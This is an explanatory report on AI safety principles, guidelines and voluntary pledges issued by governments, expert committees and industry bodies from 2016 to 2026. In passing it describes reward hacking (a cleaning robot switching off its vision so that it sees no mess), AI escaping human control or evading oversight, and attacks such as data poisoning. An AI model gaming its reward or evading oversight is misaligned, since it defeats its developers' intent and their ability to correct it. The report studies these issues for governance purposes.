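# National and regional commitments to AI safety by expert committees and industry bodies

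## What are these statements, and who issues them?

Since 2016, expert committees, industry associations and groups of companies have published non-binding statements on how to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Some set out general aims for everybody who builds or uses AI, and others list promises that particular companies have signed. China has produced both. In June 2019 the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which advises the country's science ministry, published eight principles under its own name, with no company signatories. The fifth is that AI should be "secure/safe and controllable", as DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) puts it. Five years later 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the start-up DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised,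 among other things, to have specialists test their models before each release or update.

An outsider can use the 2024 text to ask whether specialists tested a particular company's model in time. The 2019 text is too vague for this. The committee wrote that AI systems should "continuously improve" their controllability, but gave no measure, date or person in charge.

### Principles and pledges

Principles are general aims for everyone who builds or uses AI, and nobody signs them. Guidelines belong in the same category because they explain the principles at greater length. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017), a Japanese text, consists of nine one-sentence principles with a comment on each. A typical principle reads "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems."

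A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a promise signed by named companies, with no legal penalty for breaking it. It is worded with "commit" or "will" instead of "should". A pledge may also be temporary. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intend their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

("Sign" is sometimes a loose word. That White House text mentions only "several companies" and names none of them. The names came with the announcement, and ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

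### Who issues them

An expert committee is a group of specialists appointed by a government or an international body to advise it. Examples include the Chinese committee of 2019 and the Japanese conference of 2017. Such a committee has no power over companies, but ministers may listen to its advice. Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that academics tend to fill China's advisory bodies and that the government consults them on policy, whereas technology executives often dominate the American debate. Governments sometimes adopt a committee's wording. In 2021 the Chinese committee asked people to ensure that AI is "always under human control", and in October 2023 President Xi Jinping used almost the same phrase in his Global AI Governance Initiative.

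An industry body is an association of companies that speaks for its members or sets rules for them. The Information Technology Industry Council is one example. In its AI principles, quoted in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019), the council accepts a responsibility to prevent predictable misuse and also argues for voluntary, "industry-led" standards.

The line between industry and government is less clear in China. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which led the 2024 pledge, takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and a think tank under the same ministry announced the pledge. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that in 2019 and 2020 the alliance drew up a "self-discipline" pledge and made recommendations that became a foundation for China's rules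 on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore have some reason to treat a pledge from the alliance as a sign of future regulation.

Companies also pledge directly to a government, which secures the promises and announces who made them. The seven American companies did this in July 2023. The most recent case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that technology leaders gathered at the White House and that President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding".

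### Why governments choose soft law

Norms of this kind are published to guide conduct but have no legal force. Lawyers call them soft law, which Marchant, a law professor, defines as instruments that create "substantive expectations" that government cannot directly enforce. Hard law means statutes and regulations.

The usual argument for soft law starts with speed. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) uses the common term "pacing problem" for when a technology affects society too quickly for legislators to protect people in time. Witnesses told Britain's House of Lords in 2018 that a detailed AI law could be almost out of date on the day it passed. A committee can revise its guidelines without legislation or formal rulemaking.

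There is also uncertainty about the technology itself. The Japanese conference reasoned in 2017 that AI was still "in the middle of development", so it was "NOT appropriate" (capitals in the original) to treat its draft as a step towards regulation. It expected to keep revising the text as the technology advanced.

The same draft warns against placing an excessive burden on developers. Marchant finds the same worry among governments in general and links it to competition, because no country wants to hold back an industry that its rivals are encouraging. He also gives a more bureaucratic reason, which I think deserves as much weight as the others.

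AI spans many industries and government agencies, and some of its risks, such as biased algorithms or a future superintelligence, fall outside every existing regulator's authority. Soft law can address all of these risks, and it can apply across borders.

The drawback is weak compliance. Marchant expects conscientious companies to follow such texts and others to ignore them, and he warns that a company can use one as "whitewashing". Much of the language is also too general for anyone to measure compliance. This is hard to avoid, because a text flexible enough to fit a technology nobody can forecast will often be too vague to check. Some indirect enforcement is possible. Insurers can make good practice a condition of cover, and governments can use their existing powers against deceptive business practices.

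Soft law can come before regulation, accompany it or replace it, according to *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. American pledges have moved from preceding regulation towards replacing it. In 2023 the White House called the companies' promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In Basu's reading, the 2026 accord makes self-regulation the official response to a run of safety failures and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

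### Developers, deployers and frontier models

Suppose a company trains a language model, a bank builds that model into its customer-service chat, and a customer asks the chat about a mortgage. The company is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user. The Japanese conference, however, recognised only developers and users. It counted firms that offer other people's AI as users, so the bank and its customer would both be users. If the bank had trained the model itself, it would be a developer.

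A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In July 2023 the White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the frontier. Exact definitions vary, and they decide which models a pledge covers:

- In July 2023, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier.
- In the second round that September, under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the yardstick became each company's own most advanced model.
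- The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) cover models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

The July wording on particular models would not have applied to a developer that had only caught up with GPT-4 in late 2023, but the Seoul wording would have.

Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. A tester might pose as someone trying to build a weapon and see how much help the model gives. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. The companies that made the July 2023 commitments promised to limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it.

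A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish one before the next summit, in France. Each framework should set in advance the levels of risk, called thresholds, above which the company says it will not develop or deploy a model. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model gives an untrained person real help in making a pathogen.

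Controllability is the ability of people to supervise, correct, disconnect or shut down an AI system. A working off switch is the simplest example.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* notes that English speakers tend to use "safety" for things that might fail by themselves, such as aircraft, and "security" when they fear an attacker, while Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Translators therefore have to choose how to render it. DigiChina kept both senses with "secure/safe", while the translator of CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* judged "security" the better fit for most of that document. The English version of the 2024 pledge has "Safety" in its title and "safety and security" in four of its six commitments.

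The translation of *anquan* can change what a reader thinks a statement's drafters wanted. Sheehan explains that the term can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models or the control of politically sensitive content. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. Chinese leaders spoke for years of AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks the context pointed more to national security and sovereign control over AI than to the technical safety of the systems. The 2019 principles open with the same phrase, but their fifth principle also covers robustness and resistance to tampering, which are engineering matters, so the committee may well have meant both.

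China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) infers that "safety and security" in the 2024 pledge probably has the same political sense as in the standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. Ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge contributed to those standards. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly.

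The evidence does not fully support that inference. The pledge's testing clause mentions reasoning, healthcare and finance, but not political content. Companies must also meet the regulator's standards, whatever they promise elsewhere. The word *anquan* does not always have the political sense. Sheehan argues that a Communist Party decision of July 2024 used it to refer to large-scale threats to public safety, since the decision grouped AI with disasters and biosafety and dealt with online content in a separate section. Still, when a Chinese company reports that it has red-teamed a model for *anquan*, readers cannot tell from the word alone which tests it ran.

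### The main statements, 2016 to 2026

Three entries in the table need explanation. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined the Seoul list after the summit. China's most influential AI standards body has revised its framework every year. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses the second version, and the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) covered the third in September. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi commitments as voluntary agreements. The count of companies for these commitments comes from The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, whose list may be incomplete.

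| Date | Statement | Issuer | Addressee | Did anyone sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Ethically Aligned Design, first draft | IEEE, an engineers' professional society | Designers and developers | No |
| July 2017 | Draft AI R&D Guidelines | Conference toward AI Network Society, Japan | Developers | No |
| 2017 | AI Policy Principles | Information Technology Industry Council | Its industry and governments | No |
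| Jan 2019 | Model AI Governance Framework | Singapore's data protection commission | Deployers | No |
| Apr 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI | Developers, deployers and users | No |
| May 2019 | AI Principles | OECD | Governments and everyone active in AI | Governments adhered; no companies |
| June 2019 | Governance Principles | Chinese expert committee | Developers, users and others | No |
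| Sept 2021 | Ethical Norms | Chinese expert committee | Everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI | No |
| July 2023 | Voluntary AI Commitments | White House | Signing companies | 7 companies |
| Sept 2023 | Voluntary AI Commitments, second round | White House | Signing companies | 8 companies |
| Sept 2023 | Voluntary code on advanced generative AI | Government of Canada | Developers and managers of such systems | Yes, companies and other organisations |
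| Oct 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 governments | Developers of advanced AI | No companies |
| Feb 2024 | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states | Developers and deployers | No |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and Republic of Korea governments | Signing companies | 16 companies, later 20 |
| Sept 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework (new versions in 2025 and 2026) | Chinese standards body | Developers, service providers and users | No |
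| Dec 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | China AI Industry Alliance | Signing companies | 17 companies |
| Nov 2025 | AI Governance Guidelines | Indian government, from an expert committee's draft | Industry and regulators | No |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Indian government | Signing companies | At least 11 companies |
| Sept 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | White House | Signing companies | 6 companies |

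No company signed any of the listed statements before July 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Since then, governments have mostly sought signatures from the few developers of the most capable models. Unsigned guidance for everyone else has also continued to appear, most of it from Asia.

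## What did the first statements, from 2016 to 2018, ask of developers?

In April 2016 Japan hosted a meeting of the G7's information and communication ministers. Japan's minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted the group to agree on principles for AI developers. The one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, listed eight. The ministers discussed them and agreed to continue with help from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that adopted its own AI principles in 2019. In July 2017 Japan's Conference toward AI Network Society published a much longer version, the Draft AI R&D Guidelines.

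The White House published a report on AI in October 2016, and a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Britain's parliament, followed in April 2018. Industry bodies in the United States and Japan set out their own positions. Nearly everyone agreed that AI systems should be safe and that people should be able to control them, but they disagreed about how much a developer has to do to achieve this.

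### Who wrote the Japanese draft

According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017), the ministry's policy research institute ran the Conference, whose members were "advisory experts" on social, economic, ethical and legal issues. Of the 34 members, 21 held university posts, and most of the others came from companies, including NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan and Google. All seven companies also had people on the separate committee for the development principles, so firms that would have to follow the advice helped to write it. That committee also included several lawyers and the secretary-general of an internet users' group.

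In *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, an analysis of the draft from 2018, the law professor Kozuka traces the project to an early 2015 study group of twelve engineers, economists and industry representatives, with no lawyers. He also finds the Conference unusually informal. In Japan a proposal for a new law would have gone to a statutory council, or at least to a study group under a ministry's own officials. A research institute ran the Conference, and that may have left its members free to discuss self-driving cars and medicine, which other ministries oversee.

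Other ministries ran their own studies of the same subjects, and in April 2018 the Cabinet Office set up a separate group to write principles for a "human-centred" AI society. That group used the Conference's draft as one of its discussion papers.

### The nine principles

The Conference toward AI Network Society addressed all nine principles to developers:

1. Collaboration: AI systems should be able to connect to one another and work together.
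2. Transparency: people should be able to verify a system's inputs and outputs and get an explanation of its judgments.
3. Controllability: developers should pay attention to it.
4. Safety: systems should not harm life, body or property "through actuators or other devices".
5. Security: developers should pay attention to this too.
6. Privacy: systems should not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
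7. Ethics: developers should respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
8. User assistance: systems should support users and give them choices.
9. Accountability: developers should make efforts to answer to users and other people with a stake in the system.

Principles 2 to 7 concern risk. The collaboration principle is meant to spread the benefits of AI, and the last two principles are meant to win users' acceptance.

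The Conference covered only AI systems that can connect to a network, and it defined AI as any software that can change its own outputs or programs during use, for instance by learning. A system that keeps learning after its sale may stop behaving as it did in its developer's tests, so the comments on safety, security and privacy all mention this possibility. The Conference was thinking mainly of the AI of 2017, but it intended the definition to also cover artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks.

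Some of the wording had weakened since the G7 meeting. The third principle on the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' 2016 page was "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". A year later, developers "should pay attention to" controllability, and the words "by humans" had been removed. The wording on security likewise changed from "ensuring" robustness and dependability to paying attention. Some of these changes may come from translation, since the 2017 English text is marked as tentative. But the comment on controllability allows supervision by "other trustworthy AI systems" as well as by people, so the removal of "by humans" looks deliberate.

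### Controllability, step by step

Take a company that has built an office-cleaning robot which learns as it works. If it followed the Conference's comment on controllability, it would do roughly this:

1. Assess the risks before anyone uses the robot, by means of verification and validation. Verification generally confirms that a system is formally consistent, and validation confirms that it works in substance.
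2. Look for reward hacking, which means that a system formally achieves its goal while defeating what its developer intended. Look also for unintended behaviour that could appear once the robot has learned new habits on the job.
3. Run trials in a closed space, such as a laboratory or a sandbox (an isolated test environment), before the robot goes into practical use.
4. Consider whether supervision works, for example through monitoring and warnings.
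5. Consider whether the countermeasures work. The Conference names shutting the system down, cutting it off from the network and repairing it.

For reward hacking, the Conference cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. Its running example is also a cleaning robot. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision, or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. About a year after the paper came out, a government-appointed committee was directing developers to a specific research problem, though it did so in a footnote and suggested no particular test for the problem.

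The fourth and fifth steps are weaker than they look, because the Conference encouraged developers to "pay attention to whether" supervision and countermeasures are effective, and only "to the extent possible" given the technology. Read literally, this wording lets a developer who discovers that the shutdown command does nothing comply without fixing it. The Conference also did not explain how a developer could establish that a supervising AI is trustworthy. If the supervising AI also learns in use, it can drift in the same way as the robot it supervises.

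### Safety as a matter of moving parts

An actuator is the component that makes a machine move, such as the motor in a robot's arm. When the Conference toward AI Network Society tied safety to actuators and "other devices", it was thinking of robots and vehicles. Its advice comes from machine safety and has two parts. Intrinsic safety means reducing the hazard itself, for example by limiting the kinetic energy of an arm so that a blow does little damage. Functional safety means adding a device that acts to prevent harm, such as automatic braking. The Conference asked developers to apply both throughout development, to the extent possible, and to verify and validate the system in advance.

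Developers of systems that make judgments about people's safety are also asked to try to explain to users and others what the designers intended and why. This applies, for example, to a robot that has to choose whose life, body or property to protect in an accident.

A chatbot that explains how to make a poison has no actuator, so this principle probably would not cover it. The 2016 version was broader on this point because it covered danger to the lives or bodies of users and third parties however it was caused, though it left out property. Other principles in the 2017 draft, especially the one on ethics, might apply to the chatbot, but they do not mention testing for that kind of harm.

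The security principle has aged better. Besides the usual protection of information, the Conference wanted developers to consider whether an unauthorised third party could steer the system, and whether the system could withstand physical attacks and accidents.

### What the Japanese draft leaves out

Nearly every request in the comments begins with a phrase such as "it is encouraged that" or "it is desirable that". This fits the Conference's stated wish to avoid burdening developers excessively. On transparency, the Conference did not ask developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data, and it wanted readers to take trade secrets into account.

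The guidelines exempt closed laboratories with sufficient security and apply only once a developer reaches the stage of connecting a system to a network. The Conference gave academic freedom and the size of the impact on society as reasons. The exemption is partly reasonable, because developers need somewhere to run the trials the Conference recommends. But the Conference set no standard for sufficient security, so in practice the developer would decide.

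Kozuka points to two larger gaps. The Conference carefully avoided the question of legal liability and never mentioned enforcement, so it stated no consequence for a developer that skips the tests. He also worries that the emphasis on explanation could imply that a developer need only explain how a system works, after which the user bears the risk of using it. In his view, accountability can require a provider to answer for a system's results, however well it has explained how the system works.

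The Japanese ministry pursued its own draft even though academics and industry leaders had already drafted a private set of norms, the Asilomar Principles. Kozuka calls the Japanese draft "state-induced self-regulation" and suggests that it may have been meant as a safe harbour, since a developer that followed it could at least show that it had acted without bad motives. But he notes that a lawyer might see possible liability where a developer has neglected the recommended checks, even though the draft creates none. He finds the preference for soft norms typical of Japan, where strict liability (liability without fault) for new technologies is rare. The European Parliament, by contrast, called for civil-law rules on robots in a 2017 resolution.

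### Separate principles for users

When software changes in use, its users also have responsibilities. The ten principles in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) are addressed to users, businesses that offer AI services and those who supply data. The draft replaces the 2017 division between developers and users with a finer one. In the example of a self-driving taxi, the carmaker is the developer, the taxi company is a service provider, the passenger is an end user and a pedestrian is a third party. The carmaker remains involved after the sale because it continues to supply updates and further training for the car's software.

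Controllability is no longer a principle of its own, perhaps because few users can alter the systems they use. The Conference moved parts of it elsewhere. Under "proper utilization" it proposed that people should decide whether to act on an AI's judgment where this is necessary and possible, as in medicine. It suggested four considerations for deciding when a human should step in:

- what is at stake for the people whom the judgment affects, and what they want
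- how reliable the AI is compared with a human
- how much time there is for a human to decide
- what abilities the user can be expected to have

After an accident, users and data providers might help to stop and restore the system, find the cause and prevent a repeat. Loss of control comes up again under collaboration, because connecting AI systems to each other can create or increase that risk. Interactions between the systems may become too complicated for anyone to analyse, which is a problem for the 2017 idea that a trustworthy AI could supervise another.

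The language is even more tentative than in the guidelines for developers. Users "may be expected to" do most of these things, and many of the points are questions, such as how far companies should record their systems' inputs and outputs. For self-driving cars, the Conference leaned towards recording enough to investigate an accident and prevent another. It also warned that consumers might grow so fond of a pet robot that they carelessly tell it secrets.

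### The American report: no deployment without "justified confidence"

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came out nine months before the Japanese guidelines. The Council coordinates science policy across the US government. Officials rather than outside experts wrote the report, but they held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for comments.

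The Council took a firmer line on safety than the Japanese. Its report says a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners cannot reach "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable, so that using it carries no unacceptable risk of serious harm. However, this sentence directly follows an account of what experts had said at the workshops, and none of the report's 23 recommendations repeats it.

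The Council described the difficulty as moving from a "closed world", such as the laboratory, to an "open world", where a system will meet objects and situations its designers never thought of. It quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose first author had spoken at one of the workshops. Apart from reward hacking, the paper lists four problems with the cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster. It has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, without asking the owner every time. It should try out new ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

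At one of the workshops, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended extensive testing. He said developers should write a long list of bad outcomes and create specialised tests for each. The Council illustrated the need with a model that captioned photographs. Its developers had tested it and found it accurate on a high percentage of pictures, yet it labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned people "gorilla". This very offensive error was too rare to lower the average accuracy much, but a test aimed at human faces might have caught it.

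For the longer term, the Council wanted AI to become more like aircraft or bridge engineering, where practitioners know how to build a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). The Council thought much of AI was still closer to a craft that relied on intuition and experiment. In its nineteenth recommendation, it therefore asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work together towards a mature field of "AI safety engineering". The recommendation is sensible, but it does not give any particular company a task.

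None of this was an argument for a general AI law. Most commenters thought broad regulation of AI research or practice was inadvisable at the time and preferred to adapt existing rules. Those rules could be quite strict. The US road safety regulator could already recall vehicles that posed an unreasonable risk, and in September 2016 the Department of Transportation had issued guidance with a 15-point safety assessment for automated vehicles. New rules for small commercial drones required a licensed operator to keep the aircraft in sight. A developer's obligations therefore depended heavily on the product, and someone who put AI into a photo app mostly had no regulator to deal with.

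### "Little impact on current policy"

The Council also considered AI that surpasses human intelligence and escapes control. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears are justified. It expected officials and researchers to learn to handle the extreme risks by dealing with present ones, such as security, privacy and safety, and by investing in research on longer-term problems.

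This argument holds only if there is plenty of time. The Council agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and the letter at the front of the report calls it very unlikely within 20 years. But "little impact" was a bold conclusion, given that the report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, only 24 years away.

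The Council still wanted officials to track milestones that might signal the approach of general AI, such as a single system that handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks. In its twelfth recommendation, it asked industry to keep the government informed of progress, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". This is the report's only request for what AI companies know about their own future systems, and it sets no deadline or format. The Council also foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, which would make this monitoring harder.

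### The House of Lords and the "mundane" risks

*AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, is mostly about jobs, data, education and investment. The committee's 13 members, all parliamentarians, took evidence from companies, academics and campaigners. They mentioned superintelligent machines but believed the real risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They thought AI-specific regulation was not appropriate at that stage and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors.

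The Lords committee proposed a code instead of a law. *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (UK Parliament, 2018) lists the code's five principles. AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and not diminish people's data rights or privacy. All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI. The fifth principle, the one about safety, is that nobody should give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive" people, as quoted in Kelly's news report *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Crucial says House of Lords*.

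The fifth principle is an outright prohibition, which the Japanese draft does not contain. It is also much less practical, because it gives developers no test to run and no off switch to check. Its scope depends on the meaning of "autonomous", and the committee's own evidence on weapons showed how hard that word is to define. Britain's Ministry of Defence used it only for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, told the committee that this set the bar so high as to be effectively meaningless. Under such a definition, many dangerous systems would count as merely automated, and the principle would not apply to them.

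The Select Committee was more concrete about misuse. Researchers in Cambridge had told the committee that AI scientists are often naïve about how others might apply their work, and that about 1 per cent of research on applications with a high risk of misuse should stay unpublished. Other witnesses preferred guidelines to firm rules. The committee recommended that universities and research councils refuse to fund AI projects unless applicants describe how others might misuse the results and what they will do to prevent it. Funders can enforce this without a new law by withholding grants. But the condition would mostly have bound academics, because a company like Google does not need a research council's money.

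The committee admitted that neither it nor its witnesses knew whether existing liability law could deal with an AI system that learns and then causes harm. It asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to provide clarity "as soon as possible". Seven years later, the Law Commission published *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that covers who might be liable. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a taskforce backed by the Ministry of Justice takes the view that English common law is flexible enough and that courts can adapt it case by case. If the taskforce is right, there was never the gap in the law that some witnesses feared, but developers have had few ways to know in advance whether a court would hold them liable.

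Opinion in the House has since shifted. The UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020) records a follow-up inquiry's conclusion that the government should stop deciding what the ethics are and work out how to instil them in AI systems. Hansard (2026), the official record, shows that in January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on superintelligence, the subject dismissed earlier, and called it "the most pressing issue facing humanity". He spoke for himself, with help from a company called ControlAI, but he quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, on AI systems that may "evade human oversight and control".

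### What industry accepted, and what it asked of governments

Many companies were writing their own principles by 2017, and the Select Committee collected several. IBM had three, on helping workers instead of replacing them, transparency, and training. The software company Sage had five, on diversity, transparency, accessibility, accountability, and not replacing workers. In the committee's summary, neither list covers safety testing or keeping systems under human control.

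The committee also asked how companies put such principles into practice. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia struggled to say how his company made sure that staff knew and followed its principles, because "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". The entrepreneur Mike Lynch argued that voluntary measures could not work while nobody agreed on what was acceptable, and that only law would work. Eileen Burbidge, another witness, expected the market to help, since customers would prefer companies that have ethics boards and review their policies. The committee sided with neither Lynch nor Burbidge, and wanted a shared code with checklists for developers and worked examples, so that the trend for adopting principles would not become a "meaningless box-ticking exercise".

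Three collective statements from these years went further than the lists of single companies. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced in September 2016, asks its members to subscribe to tenets that commit them to making AI robust, reliable and trustworthy, keeping it within secure limits, and opposing uses that would violate human rights or international conventions. The tenets include no request for governments to refrain from anything and no provision for checks on members. The Lords committee described the Partnership's early programme as consisting of working groups on good practice, fellowships for non-profit organisations and "Grand Challenges" on long-term social problems.

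In its AI Policy Principles of October 2017, the Information Technology Industry Council accepted that technologists are responsible for designing AI systems safely, and that autonomous systems must have safeguards, adapted to the setting, so that humans can control them. This wording is stronger than the Japanese experts' "pay attention". But the council was also much more direct with governments. It asked them to look at existing laws and use caution before adopting new laws, regulations or taxes that might impede AI, and not to demand access to source code or algorithms as a condition of doing business. Companies thus accept a duty to keep their systems controllable, while outsiders get little means of checking whether they have.

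In *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Realize SDGs and Society 5.0* (2018), JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association, took a different view of the law and accepted that a provider is still responsible for a product after supplying it. Providers should keep improving safety while customers use the product, and should supply systems that "record and monitor unnatural behavior". The Conference's 2017 guidelines had concentrated on checks in advance. For software that learns in use, the continuing duty JEITA described is arguably more important than those checks, because some faults will not exist yet when the developer runs its tests.

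JEITA wanted a legal system that could provide a "safety net" if AI products produced results that users neither expected nor intended. It listed questions for lawmakers, including how to divide civil and criminal liability between providers and users, and whether an AI should count as a legal person. JEITA had a commercial reason for this, since it presented the safety net as a condition for the wider use of AI. Its main stipulation was that Japanese law should be compatible with the law of other countries, in effect asking the government to avoid rules that apply only in Japan.

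## What did the European Union's and the OECD's expert groups ask for in 2019?

In 2018, two international groups of experts began to draft common principles for AI. The European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI that June. The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019, and within days one of the experts who had worked on them attacked them in the press. The OECD adopted its own principles about six weeks after the guidelines came out. The European text is far more detailed, but neither is binding.

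### Fifty-two experts and a tight timetable

The attack came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 52 experts: 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. One working group wrote the guidelines, and another prepared recommendations on policy and investment.

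In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta also count 23 company representatives, but they add the lobbying associations to reach 26, half the group. Metzinger's three figures already add up to 52, the whole group, so he must have counted the lobbyists under academia or civil society. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought industry dominated the group too much. The software company SAP, for example, had an employee in the group and belonged to a lobby association with its own seat, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. No member was an academic specialist in data protection.

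The experts released a first draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 and the final text was due on 20 March, which left the group three meetings and less than seven weeks to deal with the comments and agree on all three chapters. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group had interrupted its discussion of laws in November because it feared that the guidelines would be late.

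### The seven requirements

The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Its seven requirements, as summarised in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), are:

1. Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions and supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system should be secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
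3. Privacy and data governance: organisations should protect personal data and control the quality of their data and access to it.
4. Transparency: people should know that they are dealing with an AI system, what its limits are and why it reached a decision.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias and make systems accessible to everyone, including people with disabilities.
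6. Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit all human beings, including future generations.
7. Accountability: someone should answer for the system and its outcomes, and people whom it harms should be able to get redress.

The third chapter of the guidelines was a trial list of questions for checking a system against these requirements. Organisations tried it out between June and December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's web page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The revised list, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), also draws on fifty long interviews with companies. It is the best guide to what the group wanted in practice, because it breaks each requirement down into actions that an organisation either has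 or has not taken.

### Human oversight

Take software that sorts a hospital's chest X-rays so that radiologists see the most urgent ones first. The group distinguished three ways for people to oversee such a system:

- A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A radiologist would confirm each X-ray's place in the queue.
- A human on the loop can intervene during design and then monitors the system in operation. A radiologist might check a sample of the rankings every day.
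- A human in command oversees everything the system does, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when to use it. The hospital's managers might decide not to use the software for children, or let any doctor overrule it.

The organisation chooses one or more of these for itself. The group's guidelines add a rule of thumb that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

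The assessment list then covers whether the people in charge have been trained to exercise oversight, whether the organisation can detect harmful effects and respond to them, and whether it has ensured a "stop button" or a procedure to "safely abort an operation when needed". Stopping safely can involve more than switching the software off. If the hospital does that, somebody still has to go through the X-rays that the software ranked least urgent, because it may have ranked some of them wrongly.

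These questions are harder to evade than the Japanese draft's "pay attention" wording. A developer whose shutdown command didn't work would have to answer no when asked whether it had ensured a way to stop the system.

### Technical robustness and safety

The High-Level Expert Group on AI divided this requirement into four parts. The first was resistance to attack, for which the group named three kinds of attack. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training data, for instance by adding X-rays with false labels. In model evasion, an attacker alters an input so that the model classifies it as the attacker wishes. In model inversion, as the group described it, an attacker infers the model's parameters, although researchers more often use the term for recovering training data, which here would be the patients' scans. The group also asked whether the organisation had red-teamed the system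 and how long it would supply security updates.

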